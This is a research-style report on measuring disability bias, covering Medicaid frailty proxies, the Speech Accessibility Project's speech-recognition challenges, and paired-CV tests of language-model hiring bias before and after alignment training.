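The redesign combines features that some states already use. It recognises 13 groups of diagnoses, requires difficulty with only one everyday activity, uses records shared between health providers, and does not require a doctor's certificate. It still misses more than half of disabled enrollees on these figures.

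The racial differences largely reflect the model's assumptions. Based on earlier research, Basu and Berkowitz assumed that claims would show a qualifying condition for 72% of White enrollees but 58% of Black enrollees, and that 81% of White enrollees but 64% of Black enrollees would obtain a certificate. These assumptions are plausible, since people who see doctors less often leave fewer records, but the simulation doesn't test them. It also cannot measure how often the rules wrongly identify non-disabled people, because the model includes only people who reported a difficulty.

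The survey answers are also an imperfect benchmark, because the ACS-6 misses many disabled people and can record the wrong kind of difficulty. Hall and colleagues found that 22% of the people with a mainly physical disability whom the ACS-6 identified had said no to the question about walking and yes to a different one. The simulation would match such people to the wrong diagnoses.

The headline figure of 31.4% is also in some doubt. Basu and Berkowitz define it as the share of disabled enrollees that the existing rules find. But when they project that the redesign would find 3.8 million more people, they multiply the percentage gain by the estimated number of all adults covered by Medicaid's expansion, disabled or not. That makes sense only if the percentages are shares of all enrollees. In the study, 55.8% of enrollees are disabled, so on this reading the existing rules would find about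 56% of disabled people (31.4 ÷ 55.8) and the redesign about 82%. These higher figures also fit better with the model's assumptions about how often conditions appear in claims.

The rules are still changing. The federal government issued detailed requirements for the exemption in an interim rule, and KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) describes the problems states may have in applying them. On 29 October 2026 a district court eased the requirements for proving frailty. KFF expects fewer people to lose coverage over paperwork if the ruling stands (*Court Decision Eases Burden of Proof to Qualify for Medical Frailty Exclusion*, 2026), but people with mental health conditions may still find it hard to qualify (KFF, *Medical Frailty and Medicaid Work Requirements*, 2026). The simulation used states' policies as of early 2024, so the rules that take effect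 in 2027 may be more accurate or less accurate than those it simulated.

### What a fairness test would see

An evaluator might test a hiring system using a proxy with the same sensitivity as the existing frailty rules, 31.4%. If 200 of 1,000 applicants were disabled, the proxy would identify about 63 of them and miss the other 137. The study gives no figure for specificity, the share of non-disabled people correctly left out. If it were 95%, the proxy would also wrongly identify 40 of the 800 non-disabled applicants as disabled.

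| | Really disabled | Really non-disabled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified by the proxy | 63 | 40 | 103 |
| Not identified | 137 | 760 | 897 |

The PPV is 63 ÷ 103, or about 61%, and the NPV is 760 ÷ 897, or about 85%. Their sum minus 1 is 0.46, so a true gap of 10 points appears as about 4.6 points. To detect a gap that small, the evaluator would need almost five times as many people in each group as with perfect labels.

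The result is sensitive to the assumed specificity. The next table shows how large a 10-point gap would appear with different proxies, again assuming 20% of applicants are disabled.

| Sensitivity | 90% specificity | 95% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% (Florida and Arizona) | 0.7 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| 31.4% (average of existing rules) | 2.8 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| 45.6% (redesign) | 4.0 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
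| 56.3% (existing rules, on the alternative reading) | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8.3 |

Because non-disabled applicants outnumber disabled ones four to one, even a low false-positive rate puts many non-disabled people in the identified group. Florida's strict rule, with 99% specificity, would therefore reveal more of the gap than the redesign, with 95%. Missing most disabled people is a serious fault in a rule that decides who keeps health insurance, but it matters less in a fairness test, as long as the people the rule finds are typical of those it misses.

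The people identified by the proxy probably aren't representative of all disabled people. Medical records are most likely to identify people with a severe condition, a diagnosis, and good enough insurance to see a doctor regularly. Suppose the hiring system selects 30% of non-disabled applicants and 20% of disabled applicants overall, and the proxy is the same as before. The measured gap depends on which disabled applicants the proxy identifies.

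| Disabled applicants the proxy finds | Selection rate of those found | Selection rate of those missed | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical mix | 20% | 20% | 4.6 points |
| Mostly people with severe conditions | 5% | 26.9% | 14.8 points |
| Mostly well-insured people in steady work | 30% | 15.4% | −2.2 points |

The system is the same in all three rows. If the proxy flags mostly people with severe conditions, who do worst in this example, the evaluator overstates the gap by nearly half. If it flags mostly people with good insurance and an unbroken work history, disabled applicants appear to have a slight advantage. An evaluator who knew the proxy's PPV and NPV could try to correct the measured gap by dividing it by 0.46, which would recover the true 10 points in the first row but turn 14.8 into 32 and −2.2 into about −5.

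If a proxy identifies White disabled people more often than Black disabled people, the estimated disabled group will also have the wrong racial mix. Suppose half of disabled applicants are White and half are Black, and the system selects 30% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants. Its true selection rate for disabled applicants is 25%. With the sensitivities in the simulation, 60% of the disabled applicants the proxy identifies are White, and their overall selection rate is 26%. This distortion is small compared with the others, but it would grow if the gap between the selection rates for White and Black applicants were wider.

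### Checking records against a medical examination

Claims can be much more accurate for identifying people with a single, well-defined disease. *Development and Internal Validation of a Disability Algorithm for Multiple Sclerosis* (Marrie, Tan and colleagues, 2021) used health records from the Canadian province of Manitoba. It counted people as having multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease of the nervous system, if they had at least three hospital, doctor or prescription records for it. Earlier research had found that this rule has a sensitivity of 99.5%, a specificity of 98.5% and a PPV of 99.5%.

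That PPV would be lower in a test of the general population. The three figures are consistent only if about three quarters of the people in the earlier research had MS. Among job applicants, of whom perhaps 3 in 1,000 have it, a specificity of 98.5% would produce about 15 false alarms for every 3 real cases. The rule must produce fewer false alarms than that in practice, because it identified only 3,703 adults in a province of 1.33 million people. Still, an evaluator who uses a PPV from a clinic's patients could badly overestimate how well a proxy will work elsewhere.

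The severity of a person's disability proved much harder to identify than MS itself. Marrie and colleagues linked the records of 1,767 people with MS to examinations by neurologists. They defined severe disability as needing at least a cane or similar support on one side to walk. The best simple rule classified people as severely disabled if they had received home care for more than 90 days, lived in a nursing home, or been in hospital for rehabilitation.

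| | Severe disability among people with MS |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.9% |
| Specificity | 90.8% |
| PPV | 70.1% |
| NPV | 87.2% |

With this rule, a 10-point gap between people with and without severe disability would appear as 5.7 points if the errors were unrelated to the outcome. That is only a little better than the 4.6 points in the frailty example, even though everyone in the study had the same disease and lived in a province with universal public health care. In a population where 5% of people were severely disabled, the gap would appear as 2.4 points at the same sensitivity and specificity. The rule would also miss most of the people an inaccessible hiring test might harm, since someone can have numb hands or severe fatigue without needing home care.

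*Machine learning to improve analysis of electronic health data on disability* (Rotenberg, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in health records generally. A diagnosis such as cerebral palsy doesn't show what a person can do or what barriers they face. Researchers have often chosen the list of relevant diagnoses themselves, and an earlier attempt to predict self-reported disability from insurance claims performed poorly. In the UK, health workers can record that a patient needs an adjustment, such as a longer appointment. These notes are closer to what a fairness test needs, but staff use them too inconsistently for them to identify disabled people reliably.

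Rotenberg and colleagues suggest starting with records that researchers can link to people's own answers about disability. In England, for example, researchers have linked health records to the census. A machine learning model could learn which patterns in the records go with self-reported disability, then estimate disability in records that have no such link. This would avoid relying on researchers' own lists of diagnoses. But the model would reproduce any gaps in the original answers, and doctors elsewhere may record the same condition differently.

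### The case for weak proxies

Zhu and colleagues argue that evaluators should deliberately use inaccurate proxies, because accurate ones expose people's private characteristics. Their method needs three proxies whose errors are independent of one another. If such proxies often agree, they must be fairly accurate, and if they often disagree, at least some must often be wrong. The method estimates each proxy's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without knowing anyone's true group, and uses those rates to correct the measured gap.

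They tested the method on records of American criminal defendants, using three programs that guess race from a name and are right about 69% of the time. When they used the guesses directly, their estimate of the racial gap in predicted reoffending was off by 41% to 51% of the gap's true size, depending on the prediction model. The more reliable version of the correction reduced the error to between 11% and 31%.

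In a second test, on celebrity photographs, the researchers estimated gender and then flipped each guess with a probability of 40%, which left only 58% of the guesses right. The measured gap in selection rates was wrong by 78% without correction, and by 9% and 20% with the two versions of the correction. With this much noise, seeing someone's label changes the odds that they belong to a group by a factor of at most 1.5, so a leaked label reveals little. The test favoured the method, though, because the researchers added the noise in the way their theory requires and generated two of the three proxies themselves.

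Independent proxies are much harder to find for disability. Diagnoses, prescriptions and benefit claims all usually depend on seeing a doctor, so a disabled person who avoids doctors will be missing from all three. The method would treat this agreement as evidence that the proxies are accurate, and would therefore correct the gap too little. A better set might combine a prescription record with signs from outside medicine, such as the use of accessibility settings, but few evaluators have both for the same people.

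### A health label nobody agreed to

Even an accurate proxy creates sensitive information about people who never agreed to provide it. Rotenberg and colleagues, who support the approach, acknowledge that a model would label people who don't consider themselves disabled and people who hide a disability from health workers because of stigma. Wrong labels can also do harm. In the hiring example, about four in ten of the people the proxy identified were not disabled, and an employer who saw the list might treat them as if they were.

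Rotenberg and colleagues reply that doing nothing also harms disabled people, whose life expectancy is 13.8 years shorter than other people's, and that missing data hides the reasons for this gap. They would limit access to the linked data and the models to researchers who study inequalities affecting disabled people, and would exclude insurers and other companies. They also want disabled people to help decide whether a method is acceptable at all, for example through formal advisory committees.

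These safeguards suit public health research better than tests of commercial systems, where a company usually holds the decisions that the evaluator needs. An outside evaluator of a hiring system could calculate the gap, report only group totals and delete the individual estimates, so that the employer never saw them. But the evaluator would still need applicants' medical records, which people applying for a job have good reason to withhold.

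## Volunteers who state their disability: the Speech Accessibility Project

An evaluator who uses a self-identification panel does not have to guess who is disabled, because the volunteers state their disability. The Speech Accessibility Project has built one for speech recognition. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign runs the project with funding from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and about 2,000 people had sent it recordings by the end of September 2025.

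### How the project finds and records speakers

The project started in April 2023 with people who have Parkinson's disease. That November it added people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement), and people who have had a stroke. All five conditions can make speech slurred, quiet, slow or otherwise hard to follow.

The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) acknowledges that many of the people it wanted to reach had not heard of it or did not trust it. It therefore recruited through nearly 15 organisations that already served them. These organisations put 4,500 people in touch with the project, and nearly 2,000 enrolled. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) has since begun working with the nonprofit AImpower.org to recruit people who stutter and with Gallaudet University to recruit deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

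*Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project recruits people with Parkinson's disease. Volunteers register by stating that they have the disease, and nobody checks the diagnosis. A speech therapist then listens to them and accepts them only if their speech or voice sounds impaired. By October 2023, 746 people had registered, and the therapists had turned away 463 because they sounded normal.

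Participants record themselves at home on their own phone or computer. They read 350 to 400 phrases, mostly commands for a digital assistant with some sentences from novels, and answer 50 to 80 questions in their own words. People tend to speak more clearly to a computer than to their family, so the therapists ask participants for the "at-home voice" they would use on the couch after a long day. A student transcribes the answers and agrees on the final text with a researcher. For the read phrases, the transcriber starts from the written prompt and corrects it to match what the person said. Participants could earn up to $180 and their caregivers up to $90, according to Parkinson's Resource Organization's *Things to Know RIGHT NOW*.

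### Scoring systems on hidden recordings

About 65 organisations use the project's recordings. They can download 1,090 hours of speech from about 1,130 people, according to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Conduct research through the project*. The project withholds other speakers' recordings for use in public competitions. Teams submit a trained model, a private server runs it on the withheld recordings, and the teams see only the score. This prevents teams from training on the test recordings and keeps those speakers' voices private.

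The usual score is the word error rate. It adds up the words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript.

Suppose someone says "how do you spell exercise". A system that writes "how do you feel exercise" has one of five words wrong, an error rate of 20%. A system that writes "how to spell exercise" has one wrong word and one missing word, an error rate of 40%, although it is much easier to understand. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) give this example in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, and they therefore also scored how well each transcript preserved the meaning. The two scores ranked the competing systems almost identically.

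The 2025 challenge used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people, and 22 teams produced valid results. The baseline was Whisper-large-v2, a public speech recogniser from OpenAI, with no extra training on the project's data. It had a word error rate of 17.82% on the final hidden test. The winning team, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, reached 8.11% by fine-tuning a public model (training it further) on the project's recordings. Ten teams did no better than the baseline.

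A later mistake shows why hidden recordings are useful. The first version of dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, a recogniser fine-tuned for the project's second challenge, was trained on transcripts that still included the written interview questions, which were not in the audio. Its developers tested it on transcripts with the same flaw and measured an error rate of 13.46%. On the hidden test its error rate was 32.08%, far worse than the 17.45% of the public model it was built from. The developers have since corrected the transcripts and released a new version.

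These scores measure accuracy for people with speech disabilities, but measuring a fairness gap also requires a comparison group, and the challenge has none. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues report that one recogniser had a word error rate of 3.4% for typical speakers and 36.3% for the project's speakers with Parkinson's. Some of that difference may come from what they read, since the recogniser's error rate for the project's speakers was 25% on sentences from novels and 51% on commands. A fair comparison would have people without a speech disability read the same prompts at home on their own devices. The 463 volunteers whom the therapists turned away could have provided this comparison, because they had the same disease but typical-sounding speech.

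### The second challenge

Three quarters of the speech in the 2025 challenge came from people with Parkinson's, because the project recruited only people with that condition for its first seven months. The second challenge, in 2026, has much more varied speakers. Its two hidden test sets together include speech from 66 people with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy, 32 with Down syndrome, 24 who had had a stroke and only 13 with Parkinson's.

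The challenge is one of 16 competitions accepted for 2026 by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Besides the wider range of speakers, it adds live transcription, which matters for people who want to use captions in conversation. The Speech Accessibility Project will divide $10,000 equally among teams whose systems no rival beats on both speed and accuracy. The main measure is now the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, so a nearly correct word adds less to the error rate than a completely wrong one.

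The final results were still unpublished in November 2026, but teams had received scores on the first hidden test set. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, report a character error rate of 7.81%, against 15.26% for the official baseline. Their word error rate of 11.69% is higher than the 8.11% that won in 2025, but the speakers in the two tests differ so much that the comparison is weak evidence about progress. Their live systems ran on ordinary processors with a character error rate of about 8%, so transcribing live reduced accuracy only a little.

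The new version of dys-asr's recogniser shows how much the mix of speakers matters. Its developers tested it on 124 people whose recordings were not in its training data.

| Condition | Speakers | Average word error rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down syndrome | 20 | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Cerebral palsy | 28 | 20.4% | 17.0% |
| Stroke | 12 | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| ALS | 29 | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| Parkinson's disease | 35 | 7.5% | 5.0% |

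The average across all 124 speakers is 13.8%. With the hidden test sets' mix of conditions, it would be 15.3%. If three quarters of the speakers had Parkinson's and the rest were split equally among the other four conditions, it would be 9.8%. The recogniser's accuracy for each person would be the same in all three cases.

### The speakers an average hides

The differences between individuals are far larger than those between conditions. The share of words that Dys-asr's recogniser got wrong ranged from 1.2% to 71.5% across speakers. It was below 10% for more than half of them, but above 30% for 12. The developers' headline figure of 11.5% is lower than the average across speakers, 13.8%, because it pools all the words, which gives more weight to people who talk more.

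To study severity, Nguyen and colleagues grouped the same 124 people by how many errors a version of Whisper made on their speech, then measured how much fine-tuning improved a different recogniser. The table covers only sentences that did not appear in the training data.

| How hard Whisper found the speaker | Speakers | Character error rate before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
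| Mild (under 5% errors) | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Moderate (5–15%) | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| Severe (15–30%) | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Very severe (30% or more) | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Fine-tuning helped the hardest-to-understand speakers most, but nearly a third of the characters in their transcripts were still wrong, 16 times the rate in the mildest group. The groups are not clinical ratings, so a person could fall into the "very severe" group because of an unusual accent or a poor microphone.

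The challenge's scoring rules hide some of the worst failures. A recogniser that responds to a two-word command with an invented sentence can have an error rate of several hundred per cent, but the rules cap the error rate for each recording at 100%. They also measure speed by the median delay, which would not change if the slowest responses became much slower. Nguyen and colleagues found that several changes that had no overall effect made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers, and recommend checking those speakers separately.

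### Many recordings, few speakers

A panel can produce thousands of recordings and still say little about a group. If a recogniser struggles with one sentence from a speaker, it will probably struggle with that person's other sentences too, so each extra recording adds less information than a recording from someone new. Statisticians estimate how many independent recordings a sample is worth with the formula

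effective number = recordings ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *m* is the number of recordings per speaker and *r* is the correlation between results for the same speaker.

One of the test panels that Nguyen and colleagues used had 508 recordings from only four people, all of whom had had a stroke. If *r* were 0.2, those recordings would be worth about 19 independent ones. Doubling the number of recordings per person would raise that to just under 20, while doubling the number of people would raise it to about 39.

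To account for this, Nguyen and colleagues drew 2,000 random sets of speakers from the panel, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a set, and recalculated the error rate for each set. The middle 95% of these rates showed how much the result depended on who was in the panel. For speakers who had had a stroke, the estimated character error rate was 8.6%, but the range ran from 3% to 17%. Many apparent improvements during the system's development were smaller than this kind of uncertainty, and they rarely recurred with other speakers.

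### What counts as an error when someone stutters

For people who stutter, the correct transcript depends on what it is for. *Towards Inclusive and Fair ASR* (Gohider and Basir, 2025) gives an example from the project's recordings in which someone says "where did did I par par park". A verbatim transcript keeps all seven words and fragments, while an intended transcript keeps only "where did I park".

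| System's output | Error rate against the verbatim transcript | Error rate against the intended transcript |
|---|---|---|
| where did did I par par park | 0% | 75% |
| where did I park | 43% | 0% |

Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested 11 recognisers against transcripts of both verbatim and intended speech, using 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stutter. NVIDIA's Canary was best for intended speech, with an error rate of 13.9%, compared with 22.0% for verbatim speech. Another NVIDIA system was best for verbatim speech, at 17.2%, but came fifth for intended speech, at 27.4%. Canary uses the words it has already written to predict the next one, which helps it leave out repetitions. The other system relies more on the sound at each moment, so it tends to keep them.

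Whether a transcript should be verbatim or contain only the words the speaker intended depends on the user. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists for *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*. People who stutter preferred intended transcripts for communication, while therapists preferred verbatim ones for assessing their clients. The researchers also reviewed 228 papers on stuttered speech and found that fewer than 20% reported working with either group.

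The Speech Accessibility Project compares each output with both transcripts and keeps the lower error rate, so both outputs in the table would score 0%. This is fair to developers, who may have different uses in mind, but someone who wants to dictate an email cannot tell from the score whether the system will fill it with repeated words. Publishing the two error rates separately would solve this with almost no extra work, because the project already has both transcripts.

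People who stutter also dispute the labels researchers use to mark stuttering in recordings. SEP-28k, the largest public dataset of stuttered English, consists of more than 28,000 three-second podcast clips. Its annotators had training but were not clinicians, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.62 for repeated words, 0.25 for blocks (when a person cannot get a sound out) and 0.11 for prolonged sounds, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A team of researchers who stutter re-examined 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter. Among other mistakes, the original annotators had marked ordinary pauses and fillers such as "um" as stuttering.

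Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, set out to write better labelling guidelines with people who stutter. They compared the two sets of Sep-28k labels and interviewed two AI professionals who stutter. They then drafted guidelines and revised them with speech therapists and AI professionals who stutter while labelling real recordings. Participants who stutter then reviewed the labels on their own speech. Some recognised stuttering from changes in breathing, which an annotator listening only for words could miss. The guidelines therefore warn developers against the common practice of cutting silence out of training recordings, since a silence may be a block.

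Even with these guidelines, people who stutter and experienced therapists often heard the same recording differently. Tang and colleagues conclude that sound alone may not be enough to identify stuttering. They also object to transcripts that leave stuttering out by default. This is compatible with the survey's finding that people who stutter prefer intended transcripts, because someone can want a clean email and still want developers to train and test their systems on speech that includes the stutter. Evaluators can meet both wishes by keeping a verbatim transcript and deriving the intended one from it.

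### Who volunteers and what they read

The people on a panel may differ from those who will use the system. A therapist at one care centre in Delaware told the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) that therapists there encouraged residents to take part and that many residents already used voice technology. People without a therapist or a patient organisation are less likely to hear about the project, and someone with an undiagnosed condition may not realise that it is meant for them. The project also cannot recruit in Texas, Washington or Illinois, its university's home state, because of those states' privacy laws.

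Screening out volunteers who sound normal makes speech recognition look worse for people with Parkinson's as a whole than it is. If the 283 people the therapists accepted had the 36.3% error rate that Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues measured, and the 463 they turned away had the 3.4% rate of typical speakers, the average for everyone who registered would be about 16%.

The project screens volunteers for a good internet connection and for the motor and cognitive ability to complete the recordings, although a helper can assist. This probably excludes some of the people whom speech recognition serves worst. Among the recordings they assessed in the first data release, therapists rated only 1.5% as severely hard to understand and 76% as normally intelligible. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) describes a similar skew in the data for the 2025 challenge.

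To protect privacy, the Speech Accessibility Project publishes age, gender and race only as totals for the whole panel, according to its *FAQ on using our data*. Users of the data therefore cannot check whether results differ among disabled people from different backgrounds, such as whether a recogniser works worse for Black people with Parkinson's than for white people with Parkinson's.

Read prompts create a different problem, because many participants read the same sentences, which can then appear in both the training and test data. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a fine-tuned recogniser had a character error rate of 2.6% when new speakers read sentences from its training data, and 6.4% on new sentences. Before fine-tuning, the recogniser made more errors on the familiar sentences than on the new ones, so the gap did not arise because the familiar sentences were easier. Hasegawa-Johnson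 and colleagues found a larger difference in word error rate, 5.2% on familiar sentences against 23.7% on new ones. The 2025 challenge dealt with this by scoring only sentences that were absent from the training data. Dys-asr's figures by condition include familiar sentences, so they probably overstate accuracy.

New sentences do not fully reproduce daily life either, because participants record in a quiet place and the project withholds recordings that equipment has badly distorted. Someone giving a command in a noisy kitchen, or late in the day when their voice is tired, may get much worse results.

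### Remedies and their limits

Recruitment quotas can stop one condition from dominating a panel. The project aimed for 400 people with each of the five conditions. The training and test data for the second challenge, which do not include everyone who enrolled, have 359 speakers with Parkinson's but only 121 who had had a stroke. Quotas for each condition do not guarantee enough people with severe impairments, so evaluators would also need quotas for severity.

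When a panel has too few speakers from some groups, evaluators can give those speakers more weight. This cannot represent kinds of speakers who are missing from the panel entirely. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their 41-speaker panel to match the conditions in the hidden test sets, which raised their estimated character error rate from 6.1% to 6.8%. The actual rate on the first hidden set was 7.9%, so weighting by condition closed only about 40% of the gap. The weighted estimate also relied heavily on a few people, because the panel's four speakers who had had a stroke represented an eighth of the hidden test speakers.

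Pay makes it easier to take part for people who cannot afford to give their time for free, and paying caregivers helps those who need assistance. Pay does not help people without a reliable internet connection, and it may not persuade those who distrust researchers. The project's partner organisations seem to have been more useful than pay for persuading that group, because people already knew them.

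Those organisations also gave disabled people some influence over the prompts and the recording software. AImpower.org describes its main role in the project as an advocate for people who stutter. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) want communities to own the data and models themselves, and cite a Mozilla Data Collective scheme that lets communities charge for their data. Community control can improve the choice of what to measure, but an organisation cannot speak for everyone with a condition, as the disagreements over stuttering labels show. Participants' control over their recordings is also limited. If they withdraw, researchers must remove their data from future experiments, but models already trained on it remain in use.

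A larger and better-balanced panel would still mainly measure how well a product works for people, rather than how organisations make decisions about them. Teleki and colleagues draw a related distinction between being represented in a dataset and being served by a system. If an employer ranks candidates by their interview transcripts, a 10% word error rate might make no difference to a disabled candidate or might prevent them from getting the job, depending on which words the system gets wrong. To find out, an evaluator would have to put panel members and similarly qualified non-disabled people through the whole selection process.

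## Invented job candidates with a stated disability

An evaluator can use invented applicants to test a hiring system, without having to find disabled people. In a paired test, the evaluator gives the system two inputs that differ only in the attribute being tested and compares its responses. Labour economists have long used this method on human employers, answering real job advertisements with matched fictitious CVs. Researchers now use it on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because some recruiters use these models to rank CVs.

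### How a paired test works

The evaluator writes a CV that suits a vacancy and doesn't suggest a disability, then makes a copy. The evaluator adds a line to one version stating that the candidate has a disability, and a line to the other stating that the candidate has none. The system scores both versions or chooses between them. The evaluator repeats this with many CVs and vacancies, varies which version comes first, and averages the differences.

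An evaluator who invents the candidates decides which ones are disabled, so they don't need records of disability status and cannot misclassify any of them. The evaluator can also generate hundreds of candidates in minutes, even from a rare group, so a shortage of real people doesn't limit the test.

Evaluators often have a language model write the CVs, but the model may accidentally make one version of a CV stronger than another. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) therefore finish each neutral CV before adding an identity cue. They also recommend writing the CVs with one family of models and judging them with another, since a model may prefer its own style.

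If the system answers yes or no to each version, only the pairs with different answers affect the result. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested racial bias by changing only the names on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, approved only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap in selection rates is

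(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points.

Some of the differences between answers are noise. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which the effects of ties and of preferences for an option's position were about as large as the demographic effects. Randomising the order keeps a preference for position from being mistaken for a preference for a group. Asking the system to choose between a CV and an exact copy shows how often it picks one when there is no difference between them.

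### Sixty rankings of one person's CV

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to disability and language models. The researchers used the real CV of one of their team, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and made a second version with four added items connected with disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked the two versions for a research job at a software company, ten times for each of six disability labels. The researchers repeated the test with a customised GPT-4 that they had instructed to avoid prejudice against disabled people.

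| Label on the added items | Times GPT-4 ranked that CV first | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blind | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deaf | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The CV with the extra achievements should have won every time. The researchers checked that GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability. In its explanations, GPT-4 often described the candidate's whole research record as narrowly focused on disability, although the four added items made up less than 7% of the CV. Given two identical CVs, GPT-4 declared a tie in seven of ten trials and picked a winner in the other three.

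This is good evidence about one CV and one job, but ranking the same CV again adds little information about other candidates.

### Two million choices between candidates

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) ran a far larger test, with 29 language models and 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation they generated 100 candidates by drawing education, experience and skills at random from US government data on what the job requires. GPT-4o supplied job titles and descriptions of past work, without names or pronouns. Each candidate appeared in eight versions, one for every combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not. A block near the top of the CV stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status.

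Each model made 70,800 choices between two CVs. The two always came from different candidates, so they differed in qualifications as well as in the stated attributes. This departs from a strict paired test, and the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

log(odds of choosing A over B) = β × (A's disability status − B's) + effects of gender, race, qualifications and order.

Disability status is 1 for a candidate who reports a disability and 0 for one who doesn't. The number β is the log discrimination ratio. Between two otherwise equal candidates, the model picks the disabled one e^β times for every time it picks the other, so a β of zero means equal treatment.

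Across the 20 models trained to follow instructions, β was −0.066. Since e^−0.066 is about 0.94, these models would select a disabled candidate about 6% less often than an equal candidate without a disability (48.3% versus 51.7% of the time in a choice between the two). Having about half a year less education had a similar effect. With two other statistical methods, which allow for more complicated relationships, the estimated penalty was 5% and 9.5%.

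Employers could hardly detect an effect this small in their own records. If a system selected 30% of non-disabled applicants and 28% of disabled ones, an evaluator would need more than 8,000 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Detecting the effect with invented candidates still takes about 7,000 choices between equally qualified ones, so a small audit that finds no bias offers little reassurance.

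Some models favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them, a difference that is hidden by the average. An employer that uses one model therefore needs a disability result for that model. The results for gender and race were much more uniform. All 20 models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. On average, the models selected women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones.

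The strict paired test by Gao and colleagues supports the findings on gender and race. None of the 13 models they tested from 2024 or later significantly favoured White-sounding names, and most of those they tested for gender bias favoured women. They did not test disability, but the change since GPT-3.5-turbo shows that a bias can reverse from one generation of models to the next, so audits of older models are a poor guide to new ones.

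The disability penalty also varied by occupation, at about 4% where disabled workers are rarest and 9% where they are most common.

### Before and after alignment training

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further on selected examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and conforms to human norms. This second stage is called alignment. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten pairs of models before and after alignment. The table converts their estimates into differences in how often the models selected each group.

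| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 2.6% more | 13.5% more |
| Black compared with White candidates | 1.9% more | 10.1% more |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 3.4% fewer | 8.3% fewer |

The last figure is higher than the 6% above because the ten pairs include only some of the 20 models.

On the log scale, alignment increased the disability penalty by 152%, but it increased the weight the models gave to each qualification by 235% to 352%. Before alignment, qualifications had almost no effect on the models' choices. The disability penalty was equivalent to losing 1.6 years of education before alignment and 0.9 years after it. Some of the increase in the penalty may therefore come from the models choosing less randomly. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew faster than the weight on qualifications, so less random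 choice cannot fully explain them.

### The proposed cause

Wang, Shen and Thaler suspect that alignment data contains too little about disability. They could check this only for Olmo-3, the one model family in their study with fully public training data. Among 110,295 examples meant to teach the model safe behaviour, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.1% race and 5.8% gender. Examples arguing for a group's equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

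The researchers also examined the calculations inside the larger Olmo-3 model. In its final layer, alignment had made the words "female" and "Black" push the model towards choosing a candidate, while "disabled" pushed it slightly away. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was also towards choosing the candidate, but smaller than the others.

This makes the explanation plausible but does not establish it. The examples make up about 5% of the data from one stage of Olmo-3's training, and other developers may use a very different mix. The researchers did not test the explanation directly by adding examples about disability, retraining the model and checking whether the penalty shrinks. They also mention other possible causes. For instance, disability law requires employers to make adjustments as well as to treat people equally, and employers may see those adjustments as a cost.

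### Are the models fairer than recruiters?

Wang, Shen and Thaler use as a benchmark a review of 169 experiments on human employers, which found that disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. The American field experiment with cover letters that Trewin cites found 26% fewer. 6% looks like a large improvement on either figure.

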